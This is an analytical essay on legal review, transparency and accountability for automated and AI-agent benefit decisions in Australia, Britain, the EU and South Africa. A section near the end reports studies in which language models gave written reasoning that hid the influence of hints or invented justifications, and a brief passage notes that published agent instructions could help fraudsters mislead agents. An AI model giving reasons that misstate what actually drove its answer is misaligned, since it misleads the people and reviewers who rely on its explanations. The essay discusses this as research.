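The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners emphasised human oversight and access to meaningful review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). While the investigation continued, the government added an escalation route for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can then change the information entered into the tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" and asked for clearer rights of appeal.

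Changing the inputs is an awkward substitute for an override. The assessor should correct wrong answers anyway, but if the original answers were right, the assessor can raise the funding only by recording something less accurate.

On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman published a finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and called for a human override. A Senate committee then demanded immediate changes to the law in an interim report (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the result and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the lower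 house.

### Is existing law enough?

Sales thinks judges can adapt the existing grounds of review case by case. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024) suggests that if a public body cannot explain how its system contributed to a decision, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again. The authority that chose the inexplicable system would then bear the consequences, which is fairer than leaving them with the claimant.

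It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at a sentence, so a strict test would make almost any decision that relied on such a model presumptively unlawful. Under a loose test, the council could escape the presumption by describing its agents in general terms. A workable test would probably require the council to produce the records each agent used and the findings it passed on, but not to explain the model's internal calculations. Even then, the remedy would help only people whose cases reached a court.

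Salem is less confident that judges can adapt. An agency cannot know every factor that influenced a model, and the model's stated reason may not be the real one, so the agency cannot be sure it avoided improper factors. Training data make this worse because they include racist remarks from social media, and suppliers often keep the details secret. Judges cannot read officials' minds either, so they check whether officials followed a proper procedure. Salem doubts that this compromise should extend to AI. Courts have to tolerate human imperfection, but agencies do not have to use AI. Software also takes no oath of office and has no whistleblower protections.

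The argument goes too far in treating prejudice in the training data as a factor in every decision. A council could test for it by changing only the claimant's nationality in many files and comparing the results. This could show whether nationality normally makes a difference, though not what happened in a particular claim. The officials who choose and supervise the agents also still have their oaths and legal protections. Salem's point about secrecy is stronger, because a court can hardly examine a system if the agency has no right to information about it.

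Caputo proposes that courts ask whether an agency has had its AI properly audited, instead of trying to judge the AI directly. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, test results, changes and known weaknesses, and get independent confirmation that it had met set standards. If the agency did both, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. If the model changed significantly, the agency would have to update the dossier and give public notice.

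This "deference to audit" would give agencies a strong reason to test their systems and give judges a task they can do well. But a good average result doesn't help a person whose own case was decided wrongly. It can also hide faults in how agents work together. Suppose the residence and income agents each raise a false warning in 2% of valid claims, independently of each other, and both pass their audits. Because either warning is enough to stop payment, the chain wrongly flags 1 − 0.98² of valid claims, or almost 4%. In 10,000 valid claims, that is 396 people instead of the 200 that either audit alone would suggest. An audit would have to cover the whole chain, including the council's settings, before a court should rely on it.

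Caputo also acknowledges that a model can produce a plausible but invented reason, officials can approve its recommendations without thinking, and suppliers can resist inspection. The proposed remedies favour administrative convenience in large schemes. Cancelling every decision made with a flawed system could affect millions of people, so Caputo suggests that courts might send decisions back for correction while leaving them in force, unless the system has systematically denied benefits to eligible people. The housing claimant could therefore win and still have no money for the rent while the council reconsiders.

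Sales, Salem and Caputo mostly discuss what a court should do once a case arrives, while Carney worries that very few cases will. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts, or roughly 400 in all, reached external review. Carney asks whether Australia's reforms would stop a hypothetical new welfare scheme with all the features of Robodebt except its illegality, or one built on a large language model.

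The reforms have helped those who do appeal. The tribunal can now publish anonymised versions of important rulings, and a senior panel can give rulings that other members must consider. The tribunal's president can refer a recurring problem to ministers, departments or an oversight body called the Administrative Review Council. Departments have three months to report what they have done, but nobody has to fix the problem. The council declined to investigate the first referral, about how income was allocated to benefit periods, although the department had already paused debt recovery. The tribunal also failed to detect a separate fault that had made some automated benefit cancellations unlawful since 2022.

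Carney's figure may be too pessimistic as a forecast, because few Robodebt recipients knew what to challenge. The rise in aged care review requests suggests that people complain more readily when they know an algorithm is involved, though most of those requests may never reach a tribunal. The thought experiment also separates factual error from illegality more sharply than the law does, since a scheme that relied on blatantly false facts would often be open to challenge for lack of evidence.

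It is more persuasive when the law itself prescribes a scheme's method. The aged care tool is close to a real example, and pressure to change it has come mainly from the Ombudsman, senators and campaigners.

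## What can the affected person and the court get to see?

In the invented housing case, the boarding pass is useful to the claimant only once they know that the travel database is missing a return journey, and the council holds the record that would show this. The claimant might ask whether the council used software, why it stopped this payment, what rules or code the agents follow, and what the logs and test results contain. Different laws cover each of these kinds of information, and legislators mostly wrote them with a single program in mind.

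| What the claimant wants | Who can demand it | What the public body can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that software was used | Anyone in Australia can read it in a privacy policy from 10 December 2026. In Britain, anyone can make a freedom of information request | In Australia, everything about the individual case. In Britain, information that would harm crime prevention or commercial interests, if the public interest favours secrecy |
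| The reasons in one case | The person affected, under EU data protection law or the AI Act, if the decision qualifies | Trade secrets and other people's data, if a court or regulator agrees |
| The rules or code | Dutch ministers had to publish the main choices in one system unasked. In Spain, anyone can request code under the transparency law | Parts whose release would do more harm than good |
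| Logs and test results | Mainly the parties to a court case | In English judicial review, documents the court does not need to decide the case fairly |

### Whether the council used software

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act will have to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, they must list the kinds of personal information their programs use, the kinds of decisions programs make alone, and those for which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the outcome.

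That last category would probably include the residence check, so an agency could not avoid the duty by adding an official's approval. The duty also covers new decisions based on old data, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*.

But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, not individual ones. A Robodebt recipient could have read that the department used computers to calculate debts without learning that it had averaged their income. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on guidance through its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) and planned to publish the guidance by September, as MinterEllison reported in *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*. Two committees of lawyers in New South Wales wanted the guidance to go beyond privacy policies. According to the legal journal LSJ, they suggested alerting affected people promptly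 and telling them whether they can seek review, and by when. Someone with three months to start a court case would find that much more useful than a privacy policy.

*The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that government in Britain has used at least 55 automated systems and that many are not well understood. A freedom of information request can reveal such a system, but only if someone already suspects that it exists.

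### The reasons in one case

The leading European ruling arose after a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found that CK could not afford it. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the result the operator had acted on.

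A Viennese court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert wanted the company to release CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. It also can't refuse to explain because the system is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

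This suggestion works badly for the housing claim. Either warning was enough to stop the payment, so correcting only one record would not have saved it. An explanation that changed one fact at a time would therefore make it seem that neither error made a difference. The council would have to explain what happens when both facts change together, which it could do only if it understood how its agents' findings combined.

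The court struck a sensible balance on trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austria's law did.

The right to this explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under *SCHUFA*, an earlier score can count as such a decision, but a council whose chain ends with an official would argue that the right does not apply.

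#### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* of the EU's AI Act lets people ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

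Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, that postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the right depends on that classification, so claimants can probably make little use of it before then. Public authorities also have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they significantly change the design sooner. A claimant could therefore wait almost four years for an explanation of an agent already in use.

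In the housing case, the older data protection right might fail because an official signed the decision, while the right in Article 86 could still apply. According to an opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc, the Article 86 right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the older right. This underestimates its value when an official signs the decision.

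A council might instead argue that its agents are not high-risk, since the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. But the exemption does not cover profiling, which under the GDPR includes evaluating someone's economic situation, location or movements. The income and residence checks would probably both count as profiling.

### The rules and the code

People affected by a system often need to know about choices its designers made long before their case. Dutch judges recognised this in a case where an environmental group objected to permits that the province of North Brabant had granted for farms near protected peatland. The province had granted the permits under a national nitrogen programme and had relied on the programme's software, AERIUS.

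According to the Raad van State (Council of State) in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), AERIUS determined whether a project needed a permit and whether the authorities could grant one. It also kept a running total of how much more nitrogen each nature area could receive. The Raad van State ruled that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions in AERIUS fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise the government would have an unfair advantage in court, because its opponents could not check the calculations behind its decisions.

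The duty to publish without a request is the best part of the ruling, since people cannot ask about assumptions they have never heard of. But general information does not always explain an individual result. Under the nitrogen programme, a project that added between 0.05 and 1 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year normally needed only a notification. If 5% or less of the space reserved for small projects was left in an area, the upper limit fell to 0.05. A farm adding 0.6 mol could therefore need a permit that it would not have needed a week earlier, because other farms had since used most of the reserved space. To check the result, the farmer would need to know how much space was left that day as well as the published rules.

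Spain's Supreme Court has gone further and ordered the release of a government program's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Electricity suppliers use the program, called BOSCO, to check whether customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. Mistakes in its setup affected thousands of people. Civio, a transparency foundation, asked for the code in 2018. The transparency authority ordered the ministry to provide the technical specification and test results, but not the code.

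Two lower courts agreed with that refusal. They held that the state owned the intellectual property and that attackers could use the code to find unknown weaknesses. BOSCO connected to tax and social security databases and handled information about disability and gender-based violence. The judges added that people could still challenge the decision itself, whatever software had helped to make it.

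In September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo overturned those rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and allowed access to the code. According to a summary of *Sentencia 1119/2025*, the court weighed the competing interests and treated access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce. Civio had argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) that governments should not use intellectual property as an excuse to hide how they decide on people's rights.

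The Supreme Court was right to reject the lower courts' last argument. A person can challenge a refusal without seeing the code, but may not realise that the program applied the wrong rule to everyone in their position. Security is a more serious objection, especially for AI agents. If the council published its agents' full instructions, a fraudster could write a document designed to mislead them. Civio's fallback request would suit this problem well. It asked for only the part of the code that made the decision, to compare it with the law.

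For the housing claim, this narrower disclosure would reveal the rule that either warning is enough to recommend stopping payment. It would not explain why the residence-checking agent treated a missing record as proof of absence, because that behaviour comes largely from the language model. Even an expert could not read the model's numerical settings like ordinary code, and the model may belong to an outside company.

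### Logs, tests and the duty of candour

Logs and test results are the hardest to get, and often the most useful. In English judicial review, the public body owes the court a duty of candour, which means it must explain fully and accurately how it made the decision, including facts that damage its case. But the parties do not automatically exchange documents as they would in an ordinary civil claim, and the court orders disclosure of particular documents only where it is necessary to decide the case fairly.

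The housing claimant might see more in a merits appeal. In English benefit tribunals, the authority must supply all the relevant documents it has. The travel record is clearly relevant. The claimant could argue that the messages between the agents are too, but would first have to know that the messages exist.

Candour also helps little when the person giving the account does not know what the software did. West Midlands Police's chief constable first told MPs that the force had not used AI, and corrected this later. A council's witness could describe the benefits procedure honestly but leave out the residence-checking agent's faulty inference, because nobody at the council had noticed it.

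Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards therefore propose making audits of algorithms part of the duty of candour, so that courts learn about the system and the data behind it. They would also require an impact assessment before the government starts using such a system. An audit would especially help the housing claimant if it showed how often the residence check failed when a journey was missing. Under Caputo's proposal, a good audit would instead lead judges to trust the agency. In judicial review, the claimant should at least be able to read the audit before a court relies on it.

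Judges would still have to understand the results. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) identifies reviewing bodies' lack of expertise as one of three main obstacles, along with poor transparency and gaps in regulation. The Viennese court needed an expert to work out what an explanation of one credit score should contain.

### The presumption that computers work

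English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament passed a law in 1999 to abolish it. The older presumption about mechanical devices then applied to computers too.

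The Post Office was introducing its Horizon accounting system at about the same time. When Horizon showed a shortfall, sub-postmasters who blamed the software had to produce some evidence that it was unreliable. The best evidence was in error logs and technical data held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, challenged the Horizon system. Her lawyers hired an expert and repeatedly asked for more data, but in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

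The presumption was therefore only part of the cause. Misra's jury heard evidence on both sides about Horizon's reliability, so the missing disclosure probably mattered more in her case than the presumption did. The presumption did more harm to people who could not afford an expert, some of whom pleaded guilty.

It was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it. The consultation closed that April. The ministry wanted to concentrate on evidence that software generates, without adding obstacles for routine evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings. That distinction is sensible, and an agent's report that "the claimant is abroad" would clearly count as evidence generated by software.

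Reforming the rules of criminal evidence would not directly change benefit appeals, where tribunals can weigh evidence as they see fit. A tribunal could still make the same mistake informally by assuming an official database is right. It would be fairer to make the council show that its residence check is reliable whenever the claimant gives a plausible reason to doubt it.

### Can the stated reason be trusted?

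All these rights are less useful if the explanation is wrong. The drafting agent in the housing case may never have received the records behind the recommendation, so its letter can give a plausible but wrong explanation.

Even a model's account of its own answer can be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

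Those hints were artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem without them. When asked separately whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X, some models answered yes to both and invented a justification each time. The rate was 13% for the small model GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and neither involved benefit claims, so their percentages can't tell us how many decision letters are wrong.

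Written reasoning seems to be more reliable when a model must work through several steps to reach its answer. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that models nearly always revealed that they had used a hint if it was complicated enough to require several steps. But the step from "no return on record" to "the claimant is abroad" is short, so a model could easily leave it out.

A council that relied on the drafting agent's letter might therefore fail to meet the EU court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". To meet it, the council would need to compare the letter with the travel record, the tax match and the findings that the agents passed on.

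The claimant may be able to get some of these directly. Data protection law gives people a right to their own personal data, whether or not a human made the final decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court indicated that this right covered the credit profile the company had created about CK. By the same reasoning, it should cover an agent's finding that a particular claimant is abroad. No court has yet applied this right to messages between agents, and the council can hand over only what it has kept. But asking for every finding about the claimant, and the records behind each one, is more likely to reveal the missing return journey than asking for another explanation.

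## How does a fault in shared data or software come to light, and who can stop it?

A claimant who obtains the travel record can get their own payment restored, but everyone else whose return journey is missing has to find and prove the same gap themselves. Recent schemes in Britain, Australia and South Africa show how long faults of this kind can last. None of these schemes is known to have used AI agents, and no ordinary appeal fixed the system in any of them.

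### Missing journeys and child benefit

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a new programme of stopping child benefit for families who appeared to have moved abroad. It is the closest real counterpart to the invented residence check. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), published in June by Parliament's independent spending watchdog. The data took this path:

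1. HMRC sent the Home Office, which runs border control, the names, addresses, birth dates and National Insurance numbers of people claiming the benefit.
2. The Home Office compared them with passenger details from airlines and returned anyone who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.
3. HMRC removed a few groups, such as people who had died and government employees posted overseas.
4. HMRC stopped the payments of everyone left and wrote to ask for proof of UK residence within a month.
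5. Staff read the replies and restored or ended the benefit. If nobody replied, they ended it.

The Home Office and HMRC both knew that the passenger details had gaps. Airlines send the details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left. The matching also used only flights, so a family that flew out had no return journey on record if they came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel, or by flying to Dublin and driving across the border to Northern Ireland. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence.

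HMRC acted on that warning in its pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. Before stopping any payment, experienced staff checked payroll tax records to see whether the person was still working in the UK. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches, and HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 cases. It found 61% of those claimants ineligible and estimated that it had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

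The same result means 1,411 eligible families, 39% of those suspended, lost their payments for a time. HMRC still considered the pilot a success. It projected savings of £14 for every £1 spent over five years, when the government usually expects at least £3 from work of this kind.

#### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. They had planned to use experienced staff, who were not available in time, and they thought the payroll records were too complicated for the temporary replacements. For trips to most of Europe, they also sent people an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

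Another change was accidental. The matching now covered absences over the previous five years, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a claim for a child born after the supposed absence.

A chain of AI agents could hide a change in the same way. If a supplier updated the model behind the residence-checking agent, the agent might raise as many warnings as before but about different people. A council that monitored only the total would see nothing unusual.

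By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot's, using figures from April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
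| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, HMRC suspended payments to 14,156 claimants (8,829 + 5,327), or 59% of the total, whom it later found eligible or dropped because they were working in the UK.

Moving the employment check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. If HMRC had run the check first and removed the same 5,327 people, it would have suspended 18,467 claimants, of whom 8,829 (48%) would still have been eligible. The travel data were too weak to justify stopping someone's payments, even with the check.

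The totals could be too high or too low. During the clean-up, HMRC let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents, so a few of those it accepted may have been ineligible. It also ended the benefit for people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

Press figures can differ from these because HMRC usually calculates its percentages from enquiries opened, while the National Audit Office used matches investigated. The pilot's rate of ineligible claims is 61% on HMRC's basis and 54% on the National Audit Office's, and both are correct. The counts also changed for months as staff closed cases.

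#### How the problem surfaced

The claimants knew they were at home, so they called HMRC, which handled 132 of their calls in the week beginning 15 September and 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. Journalists and the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, began raising cases in mid-October. HMRC realised around then that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month. By mid-November staff had run a simpler version of the employment check and restored 5,327 payments.

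The number of formal complaints about child benefit did not rise, so complaints would have given no warning. An agency that waits for complaints or appeals before looking for a fault may wait too long.

#### Who answered for the data, and who for their use

The Home Office held the travel data and did the matching, and HMRC decided what to do with the matches. The blame fell mainly on HMRC, which seems right because it had known about the gaps in the data and had removed its main protection against them. Its most senior official wrote to the Treasury Committee in November to acknowledge the effect on claimants.

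An internal audit at HMRC found that no senior official had been put in charge of the programme and that junior staff had made major decisions without enough challenge. A cross-government board reviewed the data sharing before its final approval in July 2025, but HMRC did not mention the changes agreed in May, so the board reviewed a process that HMRC no longer intended to follow. The board's job was to consider whether sharing the data was lawful and proportionate, and it left the handling of individual cases to HMRC. Each body had done roughly what its remit required, although the board later said that it would expect to hear about major changes.

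The National Audit Office did not assess the quality of the travel data, so the number of missing journeys is still unknown. This matters beyond child benefit, because the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other benefits, is considering using the same data.

HMRC also says that it used no automated decision-making, because staff made every decision to suspend. If so, the UK's special safeguards for solely automated decisions would have been little help to these families.

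HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. In mid-2026, its five-year savings estimate of £366 million was still based on the pilot. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. The savings figures do not reflect what the other families went through while their money was stopped.

A second rollout began in March 2026 at 50 new cases a week, rising to 100 in late April. HMRC again checks employment at the start, includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains in the matching, and leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland. The most valuable change is that families now have a month to reply before HMRC stops any money. Travel data will always miss some journeys, but when that happens most families now have to send a form and some bank statements instead of losing income.

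### Australia's automatic cancellations

Carney criticised Australia's tribunal for missing unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework's rules, applied largely by software, penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. After repeated failures, a jobseeker could lose all payments for four weeks and have to apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required an official to impose the penalty if the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but come in that afternoon.

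The unchanged software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* concluded that these cancellations were unlawful, because neither the officials nor the software had considered the new question. The provision that treats a computer's decision as the Secretary's could not make up for the missing judgement.

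Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, 985 such cancellations affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the employment service, according to the second of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's two reports, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

#### Why the fault lasted so long

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the framework, thought the amendment only brought the law into line with the department's existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. Before the bill reached Parliament, Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked what removing "must" would mean and told the department that it was "critically important" to discuss this. The department replied that nothing would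 need to change, and Services Australia raised no further concern.

The two agencies' quality checks could not correct the belief that the law supported these automatic cancellations. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules. Several other errors sometimes made it break those rules, but the department intended it to cancel these payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no assurance that anyone was testing whether the rules still matched the statute. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they also believed that it supported these cancellations.

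An appeal was also unlikely to expose the fault. A jobseeker would naturally argue about the missed appointment, and nothing would have prompted them to ask whether an official had considered a lighter response. The tribunal could have noticed only if it had examined the wording of the amended section as well as the jobseeker's excuse.

Outside lawyers advising the department on something else pointed out the fault in September 2023, after 17 months. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning, and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but thought it had no excuse for waiting once it had the draft advice. By continuing the cancellations, the department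 had passed the risk of being wrong to the jobseekers.

#### Compensation and the return of penalties

The department reviewed each cancellation and recommended compensation only when it thought the person would have kept the payment if an official had considered the question properly. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445. Others could send in more evidence or make a separate claim for losses such as borrowing costs.

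The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because people had to reconstruct events, in some cases from more than three years earlier, to correct the government's mistake. The department's test is also hard to apply honestly, because an official has to guess how a decision that was never made would have turned out, and the department saves money each time the official guesses that the payment would have stopped anyway.

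Some penalties returned on 26 October 2026, though not the ones the two reports had examined. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says it can again cancel payments when people fail to get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks, and suspend payments when they refuse suitable work. It is keeping cancellations for repeated failures paused until early 2027 while it builds in more human decision-making, according to its head (Duggan, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million for repairs, mostly for human decision-makers.

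One of the penalties that returned had its own serious fault, because the software had used the wrong dates to count the four weeks. The problem began in December 2020, and staff found it in September 2024 while changing the system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says in *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks* that it has corrected the dates and improved its notices. This fault went unnoticed for more than twice as long as the other, and it may have affected far more people. More than 80,000 payments were stopped under these rules in a single year before the pause, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). That figure includes both correct and wrong cancellations.

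Welfare groups opposed the restart because of unresolved legal concerns and weak safeguards, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reports a further complaint that the government had not shown how it had fixed the decision-making. The criticism is fair, because the consultancy Deloitte could not vouch for the system's decisions in a review it finished in June 2025. The department should therefore publish its new test results, not just announce that the tests succeeded.

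### South Africa's bank and database checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost no other income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications. Software then checked each applicant's bank account and government records, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as final.

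The bank check counted any deposit as income, so a loan from a relative or money held for a neighbour could disqualify someone with no income. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the drop to the new process, though changes in who qualified may explain some of it.

In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court to challenge the regulations themselves, which no individual appeal could have changed. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala held that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*). This finding goes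 well beyond a technical fault and may be one of the harder parts of the judgment to defend on appeal.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned at the hearing that extending the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, 2026). The judges asked whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online. Three months later they had still not ruled, and the social development department said it could not settle its basic income support policy until they did (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). Because an appeal normally suspends a judgment in South Africa, applicants can win in the High Court and still face the same checks almost two years later.

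Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants told the hearing that the database had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals were rejected. These are one side's figures, and people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. But if even a tenth of refusals were wrong, an appeal system that rejected 99% of challenges would miss most of the errors. A low success rate for appeals is evidence that refusals were correct only if the reviewer can look at something other than the records that caused them.

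### Who can act on the whole system?

Several kinds of institution can look beyond a single case. The table shows what each can force a public body to do, with an example of how long it took. The Dutch and Robodebt cases are described earlier.

| Institution | What it can compel | Example of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Access to documents and explanations, but no change to the system | The National Audit Office reported on HMRC eight months after the problems emerged |
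| Ombudsman | Documents and answers. In Australia, it can only recommend a remedy | Six months from announcing the Australian investigation to the first report |
| Data protection authority | Access to records, an end to unlawful use of personal data, and fines | In the Netherlands, more than four years from the tax authority's false answer to the first fine |
| Parliament | Committees can demand evidence, and the whole parliament can change the law | HMRC stopped opening enquiries about two weeks after MPs raised concerns |
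| Class action | Money for a whole group, through a judgment or settlement | One year from filing to settlement over Robodebt |
| Court ruling on the rules | An end to unlawful rules for everyone, unless an appeal suspends the order | In South Africa, 18 months to a ruling, with the appeal still undecided 22 months later |

The institutions with the strongest powers were generally the slowest. The MPs who questioned HMRC got a quick response without ordering anything, but they had thousands of angry families and a lot of press coverage behind them.

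HMRC and the Australian department both stopped their systems before any outside body had reported. HMRC took about two weeks from recognising the problem, while the Australian department took almost ten months from its first warning. Publicity probably explains much of the difference. HMRC's mistake affected thousands of people within a few weeks, and they could tell at once that it was wrong. The Australian fault caused about 36 unlawful cancellations a month nationwide, and the people affected could not recognise it. A fault in a chain of agents could easily resemble the Australian one, producing a small number of wrong decisions that each look like an isolated mistake.

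Auditors and ombudsmen are still useful, even if their findings come late. Without the National Audit Office, the public would not know that 59% of the suspended claimants were eligible or in work, or that the check was dropped because of a staffing shortage. The ten-month delay might not have become public without the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

A class action can compensate people for a fault that has already ended, but a settlement often leaves the cause unexamined, as it did with Robodebt.

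European data protection authorities have the closest thing to an emergency stop. Under the GDPR, they can temporarily ban an organisation from using personal data in a particular way. They can act against both the body that holds a database and the body that relies on it, which would help in the housing case if the council had taken the travel records from a government department. But the regulator has to know about the problem first, and the Dutch regulator lost almost two years because the tax authority gave it a false answer.

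### Rules meant to catch faults earlier

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been binding on federal departments since 2019. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it starts using a system. It must also test the data for bias, monitor the results, and tell people how to challenge a decision. The strictest requirements apply to systems with the greatest effect on people's lives, for which a person must make the final decision. The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so staff approval of each suspension would not have exempted a system like HMRC's.

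Departments must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. This requirement might have caught the move from 12 months to five years. It is less likely to have caught HMRC's dropped employment check, which staff could have seen as a staffing matter, or the Australian fault, where the software wasn't updated after the law changed. A better rule would require a new review after any change to the software, the data, the human checks or the statute. The directive is an internal government policy, so breaking it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

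The Law Commission of England and Wales added automated decisions by public bodies to its law reform programme in 2025. It can only recommend changes, so any new duties would depend on ministers and Parliament.

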